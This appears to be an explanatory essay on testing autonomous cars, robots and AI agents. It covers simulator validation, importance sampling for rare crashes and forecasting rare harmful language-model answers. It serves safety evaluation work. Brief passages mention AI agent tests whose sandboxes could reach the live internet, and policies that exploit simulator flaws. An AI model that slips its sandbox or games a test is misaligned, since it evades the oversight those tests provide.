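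Article 60 appears to apply already. Its chapter had a starting date of 2 August 2026, and the amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 don't seem to have changed that date. They postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter, to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.

### Whether to test sooner or later

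The case for accepting some risk to bystanders is that delay also leads to deaths. If self-driving cars eventually cut American road deaths by a fifth from their 2013 level, introducing them a month earlier would save about 545 lives. We also let learner drivers practise on public roads, with a supervisor beside them, without asking pedestrians for consent.

Supporters of testing can also argue that a well-run test carries very little risk. Uber's 50,000 loops totaled 560,000 miles. If the car and its operator together had been as safe as an average driver, the expected number of deaths over that distance would have been 0.006.

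This argument assumes the car is that safe, but the company doesn't know that before the test, and 50,000 loops are far too few to find out. The 545 lives are also hypothetical, since they depend on the technology working and on this particular test bringing it forward, whereas the woman in Tempe did die. Many people think it wrong to impose such a risk on someone who gets nothing in return, even if total deaths fall. The comparison with a learner driver is also poor in one respect, because a fault in a company's software is present in every car that runs it.

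I don't think Tempe itself was a hard case of this kind, because the missing safeguards were cheap.

A second operator costs a salary, and checking the camera recordings would have taken a few hours a week. Uber's crash stopped all its road testing for nine months, so a company that wanted self-driving cars as soon as possible had good reason to use both safeguards.

The dispute is harder to settle when a developer removes the supervisor. No cheap safeguard can fully replace the supervisor, and most of the evidence that would justify the removal comes from operating without one. Someone who puts great weight on consent will want a long wait and very slow expansion, while someone who counts expected deaths may accept a car that is only slightly safer than human drivers, if there is good evidence that it is safer.

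Tests of AI agents involve a similar choice. Companies run them before release to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it needs, so halting them has a drawback too. Anthropic wants a wider discussion of whether the realism of a live internet connection is worth the risk. But in its own three incidents, nobody had deliberately accepted that risk for the sake of realism, and checking beforehand whether the sandbox could reach the internet would have delayed the tests very little.

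## How simulated tests work, and how a simulator is checked

Volvo's engineers simulated the Tempe crash and counted how often the car avoided hitting the woman. The value of such a count depends on how the simulator produces it and on how well the simulator's other results match real runs.

### One run, step by step

A simulated drive is a loop that repeats many times a second. Each pass starts from a scene, which includes the shape of the road, the light, and the position and speed of everyone on the road. The simulator works out what the car's sensors would detect, for example by drawing the picture a camera would take. The driving software receives this as if it came from real sensors, and outputs a command to brake, steer or carry on. A physical model then calculates where the car will be a fraction of a second later, given its speed, weight and grip. The other road users also move,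 either along fixed paths or in response to the car, and the loop starts again from the new scene. At the end of the drive, a scoring program checks whether the car hit anything and how close it came to a collision.

Testers can simplify any of these steps. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so its simulation couldn't show whether the car would have recognised the woman in the dark. The result is mainly about the timing and force of the braking.

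The loop for a robot arm is similar, except that contact with objects matters more than traffic. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER. In one of them, the policy receives a picture of a drink can and responds with a movement of the gripper. A physics engine, a program that calculates motion and forces, updates the arm and the can 500 times per simulated second. The run succeeds if the arm picks up the can. On a consumer graphics card, the simulated test runs about seven times faster than a real one.

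Errors can build up because each pass through the loop starts from the result of the last one. If the simulated gripper ends up a few millimetres too far left, the next picture shows it there, and the policy chooses its next movement from that picture. That movement may correct the error or knock the can over.

### Replays, physics engines and world models

The simplest source of scenes is a recording of a real drive. Everything in it happened, including odd behaviour that no programmer would have thought of. But the people in the recording can't react to the software, which is also the weakness of shadow mode. If the software brakes where the human driver didn't, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and may drive straight through the simulated car. The scoring program then counts a crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. A replay can also hide a crash, because a cyclist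 who swerved around the original car will swerve again even if the software's driving would not have prompted her to.

Engineers can add modelled road users that do react, but the test is then only as good as the model of their behaviour. The camera footage is also limited because it shows the street from one route only. Software can rebuild the street in three dimensions and draw it from a new position, but Waymo (2026) reports that these reconstructions break down visually when the simulated route is too different from the recorded one.

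With a physics engine, testers build the scene themselves and can repeat it exactly. Every object needs a shape, a weight and a friction coefficient, and testers rarely measure all of these. Li and colleagues gave most objects a uniform density, which they looked up with GPT-4 or a Google search, and estimated friction from the material. They chose these approximations because they wanted a simulator just realistic enough to show which policies do better, and an exact copy of a real room takes far more work.

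A world model learns from recordings to predict what the cameras will show after a given action, so it needs none of these measurements. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes one that Google DeepMind made by further training its video generator, Veo 2, on recordings of robots. The world model receives the current pictures from four cameras and the movements the policy has planned, and generates the pictures that should follow. The policy uses those pictures to plan its next movements. A person then watches the eight-second video and judges whether the robot succeeded. The team can edit the first picture to add an unfamiliar toy or a coloured tablecloth, which is much quicker than creating a new scene for a physics engine.

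In February 2026, Waymo announced a world model for driving, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3. It generates both camera images and lidar, the laser measurements that the cars use to judge distance. Engineers can change the weather, move other road users, or simulate what would have happened if the car had driven on instead of giving way. They can also convert ordinary dashcam video into what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded. Because Genie 3 learned from a large and varied set of videos, the system can produce scenes that Waymo's cars have never encountered, such as a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac or an elephant in the road. The announcement includes many of these scenes but no figures comparing simulated drives with real ones, so it is not yet evidence that the car would behave the same way in reality.

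World models can also generate events that couldn't happen. In one of the Veo videos, an object appears from nowhere while the gripper is handling another. That error is easy to spot, but it is worse if a failed grasp turns into a success. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared world models with a conventional simulator on 240 sequences of robot movements from four policies, and found that existing world models often did this. On average, the success rate in the world models was 0.919 times the rate in the conventional simulator, plus 8.7 percentage points. A policy that succeeded in 10% of the conventional simulator's runs would therefore appear to succeed about 18% of the time, and one that never succeeded would score nearly 9%. A new training method cut the average error from 12.9 points to 7.1, though this only measures agreement with another simulator.

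Some simulators combine these methods. PolaRiS (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs a room's appearance from a few minutes of video and simulates contact with a physics engine. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes a driving simulator that generates its pictures with a world model but calculates traffic and physics separately. If a generated picture leaves out a car, the simulator still tracks the car's position.

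### How a small gap can reverse a result

Badithela and colleagues trace the simulation-to-reality gap in robotics to differences in lighting and texture, and to inaccurate models of contact and friction. A simulated robot arm may also respond to commands differently from the real one. When Li and colleagues copied the real controller's settings into their simulator, a sequence of movements that had picked up a real can missed the simulated one. They had to adjust the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the simulated arm followed the real arm's path. In driving simulations, the behaviour of other people is another source of error.

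Policies can be sensitive to appearance. A version of the policy Octo never picked up the can when the simulated arm had an untuned texture, but it succeeded 29.3% of the time with one of the textures the team had matched to the real arm. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and confirmed that Octo was more sensitive to such changes than a rival policy. The simulator had revealed a weakness in Octo, but the score of 0% was far too low for an ordinary arm.

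Making part of a simulation more realistic doesn't always bring its results closer to real ones. In tests with drawers, simulated and real success rates differed by 27 percentage points before any corrections. When Li and colleagues matched the textures of the drawer and the arm but left the background artificial, the difference grew to 33 points. It fell to 14 when they matched the background too. They suspect that the inconsistency between parts of the scene confused the policies.

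A gap that affects two systems differently can change which one looks better. Suppose two invented braking controllers approach a pedestrian at 15 metres per second, or about 34 miles per hour. Controller A waits 0.8 seconds to be sure of what it has detected, then brakes as hard as the tyres allow. Controller B starts after 0.3 seconds but slows down by only 5 metres per second squared. The stopping distance is

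v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. The simulator assumes that the tyres can manage 8 metres per second squared, but the real road is damp and they manage only 6:

| | Stopping distance in simulation | Stopping distance on the real road |
|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 26.1 m | 30.8 m |
| Controller B | 27.0 m | 27.0 m |

In simulation, both cars stop for a pedestrian 28 metres away, and A stops sooner. On the real road, A hits the pedestrian at about 13 miles per hour. B stops sooner than A if the real grip is below 7.5 metres per second squared, only 6% less than the simulator assumed.

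World models can have the same problem. Many of them build each picture in a series of refinement steps, and testers can save computing time by using fewer. In *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026), some world models that used only two steps ranked the robot policy Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots, so a team relying on them could have chosen the wrong policy. World models of a different design kept the right order with two steps.

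### Paired runs and three different claims

Testers need paired runs to justify trust in a simulator. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out that a realistic picture is not enough. In a paired run, testers place the objects, run the policy on the real robot, recreate the same starting position in the simulator and run the policy again. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) did this from 20 starting positions per task.

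Paired runs can support three claims about a simulator: that it ranks systems in the right order, that it predicts how often each one succeeds, and that its failures are the ones that happen in reality. *GigaWorld-1* (2026), a study of world models for testing robots, makes a similar distinction. A simulator can do well on one and badly on another, as in this invented example with three policies:

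| | Real success rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 78% |
| Policy B | 60% | 30% | 41% |
| Policy C | 40% | 10% | 58% |

Simulator 1 ranks the policies correctly, but every rate it predicts is 30 points too low. Simulator 2's rates are off by only 13 points on average, but it wrongly ranks C above B.

The usual measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

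r = Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[ Σ (Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ (Sᵢ − S̄)² ]

Here Rᵢ and Sᵢ are the real and simulated success rates of policy i, and R̄ and S̄ are their averages. The coefficient is 1 when the points lie exactly on any rising straight line. Simulator 1 therefore scores 1 even though its success rates are wrong, and Simulator 2 scores 0.54.

Li and colleagues object that r can change drastically because of chance when the policies are about equally good. It also penalises a simulator whose results follow a curve, even if the order is right. They therefore proposed the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each policy, testers look for others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and note the largest difference in real success rate among them. If there are none, they note zero. The MMRV is the average over all N policies:

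MMRV = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × [1 if the simulator orders i and j wrongly, otherwise 0]

Simulator 1 has an MMRV of zero. Simulator 2 ranks B and C in the wrong order, and their real success rates differ by 0.2, so its MMRV is (0 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.13. Swapping two nearly equal policies hardly raises the MMRV, which is sensible, because choosing the worse one makes little difference. But a low MMRV can therefore be misleading. If the real success rates all lie within five percentage points of one another, the MMRV can't exceed 0.05, even if the simulator ranks the policies at random.

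A team choosing between two policies needs them ranked correctly, so Simulator 1 would serve it well, but a hospital deciding whether a robot is reliable enough needs the actual rate. If a simulator's estimates are consistently too low, the team can use paired runs to correct them, though only as precisely as those runs allow.

### How well simulators have done

SIMPLER covered seven policies, including one at three stages of its training, and about 1,500 runs. For six of the policies on three kinds of task, the average r was 0.92 and the average MMRV was 0.056. Li and colleagues also tried a common shortcut, measuring how closely a policy's movements match held-out human demonstrations, but its average r was only 0.31.

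The number of policies is also a sample size. On the task of moving one object near another, the correlation (r) across six policies was 0.855. If those six were a random sample of the policies a team might test, the 95% confidence interval would run roughly from 0.14 to 0.98. Six policies are therefore too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

Later results were mixed. Zhou and colleagues found that one newer policy did very poorly in SIMPLER at putting an aubergine in a sink but usually succeeded on the real robot. A team that relied on the simulator would have rejected a good policy. Jain and colleagues also report that SIMPLER's results no longer correlate strongly with real ones for recent policies, and its method of pasting in a real background doesn't work with cameras that move with the arm.

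PolaRiS, from Jain and colleagues, builds simulated scenes from video. A user films the room and the robot for a few minutes each, and the software produces a scene in about half an hour. Before the test, the team can briefly train each policy on simulated demonstrations to adapt it to the simulator's visuals. The disadvantage is that the simulator then tests a slightly different policy from the original. Jain and colleagues report that the simulated results had an average correlation (r) of 0.9 with their own real runs, and 0.98 with the scores from RoboArena.

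Six months later, another team tested its own policies in both PolaRiS and a new simulator. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports an average r of 0.911 for the new simulator and an average more than 0.59 lower for PolaRiS, or at most about 0.32. *SimFoundry* notes that PolaRiS does better with the extra training, which may explain part of the difference, and the team had an interest in the comparison. Even so, the correlation for PolaRiS fell from about 0.9 to about 0.3 when the policies and tasks changed. One explanation, from the video survey, is that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new policy that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulation.

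Google DeepMind ran the largest check of a world model among these studies, using eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy, five tasks and more than 1,600 real runs. In familiar conditions, across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the world model ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were too low. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* reports the opposite bias, with simulated scores slightly higher than the real ones. Without paired runs, a team wouldn't know whether to adjust a simulated success rate up or down.

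*RoboWorld* (2026) reports an even closer match. For eight policies, its world model's scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard, and the whole test took the equivalent of 100 hours on one high-end graphics processor. By the same rough calculation, the interval runs from 0.94 to 0.998, so this result is fairly solid even with eight policies. The agreement improved as the team added runs from more scenes and tasks. That is encouraging for general rankings, but the result is weaker evidence about any single task, because errors on individual tasks can cancel out in an average.

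### The same score with different failures

A simulator can predict the right failure rate even if the simulated robot fails in different ways from the real one. Suppose a real robot picks up a cloth but drops it on the way to the basket, while the simulated robot reaches for the basket instead of the cloth. Both runs count as failures, but an engineer who watched only the simulated run would try to improve the robot's choice of object, when the problem is its grip.

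Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, looked for such differences in seven world models. Their main reference was a conventional simulator, in which five policies each attempted 20 two-armed tasks 50 times, or 5,000 runs in all. They classified each failure as a mistake in planning, such as choosing the wrong object, or in execution, such as dropping it. The world models' rates for the two kinds of failure were wrong by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. The models, including the one that best tracked overall success rates, were also poor at showing which policies tended to fail at which stage of a task.

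For safety, the harm done during a run may matter more than whether the run succeeded. In *ManiGuard*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave robots household tasks with separate safety rules, so a robot could finish a task but break a rule by spilling something or knocking something over. In simulation, 6% to 21% of successful runs broke a rule. Two policies with nearly the same success rate differed by six percentage points in how often they broke a rule, so a simulator checked only on success rates could still be wrong about which policy is safer.

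A policy can also look safe because it does very little. Policies with no extra training for these tasks seemed safe in 78% to 83% of runs, but in the runs where they engaged with an object, they broke a rule 30% to 54% of the time. A simulator will therefore make a robot seem safer than it is if the robot hesitates more in simulation than in reality, perhaps because the simulated images look unfamiliar. Peng and colleagues also tested policies on a real robot arm, in scenes that roughly matched the simulated ones. The real and simulated results agreed only partly, and the team regards simulation as a useful but imperfect guide to real safety problems.

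### Four live tests of a warship's defences

Robot researchers can do hundreds of paired runs, but the US Navy had to check a simulator against only four live tests. The simulator, called the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed, estimates how likely a ship is to stop every missile in an attack. It links separate models of the ship's radars, defensive missiles and command system with models of the weather and the incoming missiles.

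Thomas and Dickinson (2015) explain in *Validating the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed Using a Statistical Approach* that there were so few live tests because they are expensive and because safety rules allow a crewed ship to face only one of six categories of cruise missile, with restrictions. For most of the other categories, the Navy uses a remote-controlled ship. A briefing from NDIA (2015), an American defence industry association, adds that there was no single place where missiles, countermeasures and measures to make the ship harder to detect could be tested together. The plan for the USS America was one live test and 30 simulated runs against each of four threats.

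A live test gives only one answer to the main question, which is whether the ship stopped the whole attack. Thomas and Dickinson therefore proposed comparing measurements taken along the way. With two incoming missiles and four defensive ones, each test gives two detection distances, four distances at which the ship intercepts a missile, and four distances by which a defensive missile misses its target. For detection distance, their statistical model is

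distance = β₀ + β₁ × (live or simulated) + β₂ × (threat) + β₃ × (live or simulated × threat) + error

Simulated and live test results differ overall if β₁ is clearly different from zero, and they differ more for some threats than for others if β₃ is.

More simulated runs barely improve this comparison. The standard error of the difference between live and simulated averages is

σ × √(1/L + 1/M)

where σ is the variation between runs, L is the number of independent live measurements and M the number of simulated ones. The two detection distances in one test may be nearly identical, because similar missiles fly similar paths. In the worst case, four live tests give L = 4, and 20 simulated runs per threat give M = 80. The standard error is then 0.51σ. With an infinite number of simulated runs, it would still be 0.50σ.

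Thomas and Dickinson calculate that this comparison would detect an error of σ in the simulator's average only 49% of the time in the worst case, and 79% if the two distances in each test were completely independent. By the formula above, unlimited simulation would raise the 49% to only about 52%. Four more live tests would raise it to about 77%, but the Navy had no more to add.

An analysis can also easily find a difference that isn't there. Thomas and Dickinson generated artificial data in which live and simulated results were equally good but the two distances in each test were closely related. An ordinary analysis, which treated every distance as independent, gave a p-value of 0.0485, wrongly indicating a difference. Accounting for the relationship raised the p-value to 0.21.

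The more serious problem arises when the comparison finds no difference. Thomas and Dickinson treat this as support for the simulator, although they admit that it is weak evidence. In the worst case, a simulator that is wrong by σ would pass about half the time. The Navy would do better to set a margin of tolerable error in advance, as with two language models that get the same score. But with four live tests the confidence interval extends about σ either way, so even a perfect match would not rule out a substantial error. One test per threat also can't show whether a simulator has the wrong average or merely the wrong amount of variation.

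### Conditions that nobody can check

The Navy wanted the testbed mainly for threats and weather that it couldn't include in live tests. Even a perfect match on the four available threats would not have shown that the testbed simulated the others accurately. Developers of cars and robots have the same problem, because they most need simulation where real runs are too dangerous, which is also where they have the fewest real runs to check it against. Waymo can compare simulated rain with real rain, but it probably can't do the same for a tornado.

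Some evidence suggests that simulators become less reliable near the point where a policy starts to fail. Zhang and colleagues looked for small changes to a scene, such as moving an object, that sharply reduced a policy's success rate in the reference simulator. In 95.2% of their comparisons on two-armed tasks, the world models underestimated the drop in success rate. A world model with this fault could show a robot coping well with a displaced basket when the robot would actually fail most of the time.

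Google DeepMind's team used edited pictures to predict how its best policy would cope with four changes: a new background, small toys lying around, large toys lying around, and an unfamiliar object to pick up. The team then built the same scenes in reality to test the predictions. The world model's predictions put the four changes in nearly the right order of difficulty, with an MMRV of 0.06 and an r of 0.86.

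The team also used the world model to look for dangerous behaviour. The simulated robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and when told to close a laptop, it closed the laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the team staged these scenes with props, the real robot behaved the same way. This confirms that the simulator can find real hazards, but the tests don't show how many it misses, because the team reports restaging scenes where the simulator had predicted a hazard, and any hazards it missed would be in other scenes.

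Engineers can partly close this gap by approaching the danger in steps. They can compare simulated and real braking on a test track at 20, 30 and 40 miles per hour, with a dummy in place of the pedestrian, and see whether the difference grows with speed. They can also test the tyres, brakes and sensors separately at their limits. With both methods, they must still judge how far the results apply beyond the conditions tested. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, conclude that engineers still lack rigorous ways to measure how faithful a driving simulator is, or to translate that faithfulness into a level of risk.

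### What authorities ask for

Regulators mostly ask developers to justify a simulator for a particular use rather than set one pass mark for all simulators. The UN's forum on vehicle regulations has published guidelines for assessing automated driving that combine simulation with track tests, road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. Under these guidelines, a manufacturer that relies on simulation should show what its simulator can and can't do, how closely it matches physical tests, whether the software and data are sound, whether staff know how to use it, and whether it suits the roads and situations in question. The European Union wrote a similar assessment into its 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, which makes it binding there. The UN forum has also been drafting binding rules.

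The US Department of Defense requires accreditation, an official decision that a model is acceptable for a stated purpose. Its *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025) covers the statistics behind such decisions, including hypothesis tests and uncertainty, and calls for testers, engineers and project managers to share an understanding of what makes a good test.

Under the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2023 guidance on computational models for medical devices, the developer first states the question it wants to answer and what part the model will play in answering it. The amount of evidence needed to support the model then depends on how much the decision relies on the model compared with other evidence, and how much harm a wrong decision could do. A simulation that helps choose which version of an implant to test in the laboratory therefore needs less checking than one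 that replaces the laboratory test.

This is a sensible way to set the standard, but the standard is hardest to meet when a simulator replaces a trial too dangerous to run. The simulator then strongly influences the decision, and its errors could have serious consequences, but there may be hardly any real runs to support it. The FDA's guidance also covers only models based on physical or other scientific principles and excludes stand-alone machine-learning models. The maker of a surgical robot who tested it in a learned world model would therefore need a different standard.

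## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulated crash hurts nobody, but a rare one still takes a great many runs to find. Suppose a car crashes once in a million simulated drives, and its developers want to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10%. If the simulator draws each situation as often as it occurs in real traffic, the relative standard error after N runs is

ε = √[(1 − p) / (Np)], so N ≈ 1 / (pε²)

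where p is the crash rate. With p = 10⁻⁶ and ε = 0.1, N is 100 million. The developers need about 100 crashes, and they get only one per million runs.

If each run takes a second, a thousand processors would finish in 28 hours. A large company could afford that once, but perhaps not after every software update. The same processors would need 116 days for a crash a hundred times rarer.

### Importance sampling

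Nearly all of those 100 million drives are uneventful. With importance sampling, testers simulate dangerous situations more often than they really occur, then correct for this in the result:

1. They estimate P(x), the probability of each situation x in real traffic.
2. They choose another set of probabilities, q(x), that makes dangerous situations more common.
3. They draw N situations using q and run the software in each.
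4. They give each crash a weight of P(x)/q(x), and count every run without a crash as zero.
5. They add up the weights and divide by N.

As a formula, the estimated crash rate is

p̂ = (1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average, because a situation that comes up ten times too often counts for a tenth as much. This works only if q gives every situation that could end in a crash some chance of being drawn.

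In an invented example, another car cuts in sharply on one motorway drive in 10,000, and the software crashes in 1% of these cases. Suppose it never crashes otherwise, so the true rate is one in a million. The testers do 20,000 runs and make half of them cut-ins:

| | Cut-ins | All other traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real drives | 0.01% | 99.99% |
| Share of simulated drives | 50% | 50% |
| Weight of each crash | 0.0002 | 2 |
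| Expected crashes | 100 | 0 |

The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 20,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of 10% of its value. Getting the same precision from ordinary runs would take 100 million of them, 5,000 times as many.

As O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, an ideal sampler would draw only situations that end in a crash, in their natural proportions. Every weight would then equal the crash rate, so a single run would give it exactly. But nobody can build this sampler without already knowing the crash rate.

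### A precise but wrong answer

Now suppose the car has a second fault. On one drive in 1,000, the car meets a white lorry against a low sun, and in 1% of these cases the software fails to see the lorry and the car crashes. This adds ten crashes per million drives, so the true rate is 11 per million.

The testers' 10,000 runs in other traffic include only about ten with the lorry, so there is a 90% chance that none of the lorry runs ends in a crash. The testers would then report one crash per million, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 1.2. If they do see one lorry crash, its weight of 2 adds 100 per million to the estimate, raising it to about 101. Over many repeated tests, the estimates would average 11 per million, so the method is unbiased, but no single test is likely to give an estimate near 11.

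The standard error does not account for kinds of crashes the testers missed, because they calculate it from the crashes they saw. If they simulated only cut-ins, they would estimate a rate of about one per million every time, and more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong number.

In *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, the assurance company DNV recommends mixing in ordinary runs to guard against a poorly chosen sampler, an approach it calls a defensive mixture. The mixture prevents very large weights, and the ordinary runs also show how much remains unknown. By the rule of three, 10,000 ordinary runs without a crash still allow a crash rate of up to about 300 per million in traffic without cut-ins. The testers have therefore measured the danger of cut-ins well but know little about other dangers.

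The underlying paper, Dietrich and colleagues' *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), adds an upper limit on the failure rate that holds with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%. Dietrich and colleagues tested the method on simulated cruise control and a simulated drone, and DNV reports tighter limits than with ordinary sampling in both cases. Such limits can still be very loose. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard way to calculate them, and for 20,000 runs with weights of up to 2 it gives a 99.9% limit 2.6 percentage points above the estimate, which is useless for a failure rate of a few in a million.

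### Letting near misses guide the sampling

Testers often don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. With the cross-entropy method, which O'Kelly and colleagues used, a computer simulates a batch of drives and picks out the most dangerous, say the worst 1%. It can rank them by time to collision, which is how soon two vehicles would touch if neither changed speed or direction. It then makes drives like these more likely and repeats the process. After enough rounds, the testers fix the probabilities and do the final runs.

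This can go wrong when crashes happen in several unrelated ways. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) warns that estimates can be unstable in this case. If the first batch contains near misses involving cut-ins but none involving white lorries, the computer will simulate more cut-ins and may never find the failure involving white lorries.

Subset simulation breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events. A crash might require the time to collision to fall below three seconds, then below two, and so on. If there are six steps and each has a probability of one in ten given the one before, the crash rate is one in a million. For each new step, the computer starts from the runs that got that far and changes them slightly. If the runs were independent, 5,400 per step, or 32,400 in total, would give a standard error of 10%. In practice it takes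 more runs, because the slightly changed copies resemble one another. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines such steps with importance sampling and reports accurate estimates of probabilities from one in 100 down to one in 100,000 on numerical examples.

Neither method helps much with a fault that gives no warning. If the software suddenly swerves into a barrier for no visible reason, there may be no near misses to follow.

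### Searching for failures without estimating a rate

Engineers who want to fix a system may not need a failure rate. In adaptive stress testing, a learning algorithm controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as sensor noise or the moves of other drivers. It gets a reward for causing a failure, and a larger one if the disturbances were fairly likely. The engineers get examples of plausible failures, but they can't tell how often such failures would happen, because the algorithm steers every run towards a failure.

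*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports the first use of adaptive stress testing on a commercial self-driving lorry system. Adaptive stress testing and a second method, which generates failures with a diffusion model, both found rare failures where ordinary simulation found none. The researchers then looked for patterns of sensor noise shared by the failures, which could help engineers find the cause. The paper groups both methods under importance sampling, but neither gives a failure rate without importance weights.

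A long list of failures can also mislead engineers about what to fix. Zhao and colleagues, in their paper on scenario-based testing, cite a study of large IBM programs in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of use. Repairing a thousand such faults would prevent as many failures as repairing one that causes a failure every five years. Testing every category of situation on a list doesn't help either, because the list doesn't show how often each one occurs.

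### Two studies of simulated traffic

In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues simulated six vehicles on a two-kilometre stretch of the I-80 motorway in California. The driving software under test controlled one vehicle, and neural networks trained on videos of real traffic on that road controlled the other five. The team estimated how often the time to collision would fall below a set fraction of a second, and reported that its sampling method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation.

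For software without a camera, 100,000 runs with the sampler gave a rate of 19.8 per million for the rarest events, with a standard error of 8.9. As a check, 1.3 million ordinary runs gave 12.4 per million, with a standard error of 3.1, so chance could explain the difference. At a less strict threshold, the sampler gave 1,080 per million and the ordinary runs gave 1,330. This gap is about two and a half standard errors, which suggests the sampler may have missed some dangerous drives.

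The saving is also smaller than it looks, because the 100,000 runs exclude the 500,000 (100 rounds of 5,000) that the team used to train the sampler for this software. If the team had used all 600,000 runs for ordinary simulation, the standard error for the rarest events would have been about 4.5 per million, half of what it was with the sampler. The sampler was more worthwhile for software with a camera, whose runs took about 15 times as long. Training took only 20,000 runs, and the standard error for the rarest events was 18 per million, compared with at least 29 per million for the same total number of ordinary runs.

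Feng, Sun and colleagues reported much larger savings, from a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold, in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023). They had to keep the weights from becoming wildly uneven. The weight of a drive is the product of the ratios for every choice that every modelled driver makes, so small changes in behaviour can have a large effect on it. Eight drivers who each choose ten times a second make 800 choices in ten seconds. If the sampler makes each of those choices 1% more likely than in reality, the weight is about 1/2,900.

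Feng and colleagues let the traffic behave normally except at selected moments, when one car might make a dangerous move. A neural network set the probability of that move. It learned only from moments when another car's behaviour could affect the risk of a crash, and the other 99.8% of time steps in the basic experiment were discarded.

That experiment simulated 400-metre drives on a two-lane motorway. To estimate the crash rate to within 30% with 90% confidence, the team needed an average of 91,000 runs, compared with 190 million ordinary ones. The team also checked its estimate against 234 million ordinary runs, and the crash rates matched. This check is valuable, but the ordinary runs produced only about 37 crashes, so the crash rate calculated from them could be off by about a third.

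An earlier version of the training shows how a sampler can fail. The network collected its own data, and the weighted estimate of the crash rate was too low even though crashes became more and more frequent, which looked like progress. The network couldn't learn that a dangerous move led to crashes if it never sampled that move, and training even favored avoiding crashes with large weights. The team fixed this by collecting the data with a separate, unchanging policy that made a dangerous move 1% of the time.

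The hundred-thousandfold reduction in test runs comes from tests with a real car on two tracks in Michigan, surrounded by virtual traffic. The team needed 156 runs on one track and 117 on the other, and calculated that ordinary testing would have taken more than 20 million. It had simplified the traffic models because the full version would have required about 10,000 laps. The car also received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio, so the tests didn't show whether its own sensors would have detected them.

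Both studies based their modelled drivers on recordings of real traffic, but neither compared its estimated crash rate with the same software's crash rate on real roads. The close matches show that the sampling worked within the simulator. Feng and colleagues write that results in their simulated traffic can represent a vehicle's real-world safety, but their experiments don't establish this.

### Forecasting rare answers from language models

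Developers of language models face a similar problem of scale, because they may test a model on a thousand queries while its users send billions a day. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast the worst behaviour in a large set of queries from a much smaller set.

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same query. A query that it refuses today therefore still has some probability of producing a harmful answer, perhaps one in a million. The team measured this probability for each test query, then looked at how the highest value grew with the number of queries. In an invented example, the worst query in a typical hundred produces a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the worst in a thousand does so once in 10,000:

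| Number of queries | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst one | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | measured |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ | measured |
| 10,000 | 10⁻²·⁶⁷, or 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or 1 in 60 | forecast |

With each tenfold increase in queries, the exponent shrinks to two thirds of its previous size. The general formula is

−log Q(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

where Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, and C and k are constants. Jones and colleagues fitted the constants to the ten highest values in each test set. Extreme value theory, the study of the largest values in a sample, offers some reason to expect this pattern, but using only ten values makes the forecast sensitive to which queries happen to be in the test.

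The team generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability of failure for any query in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the team used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumes scores are normally distributed.

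The average error was a factor of about 50, so if that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, some of the errors must have been very large. An error that large may be harmless if the forecast and true probabilities are both tiny, but it matters if the true probability is one in ten.

These results mostly concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the team could calculate directly from the model. In a smaller test that counted any answer containing a key term, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

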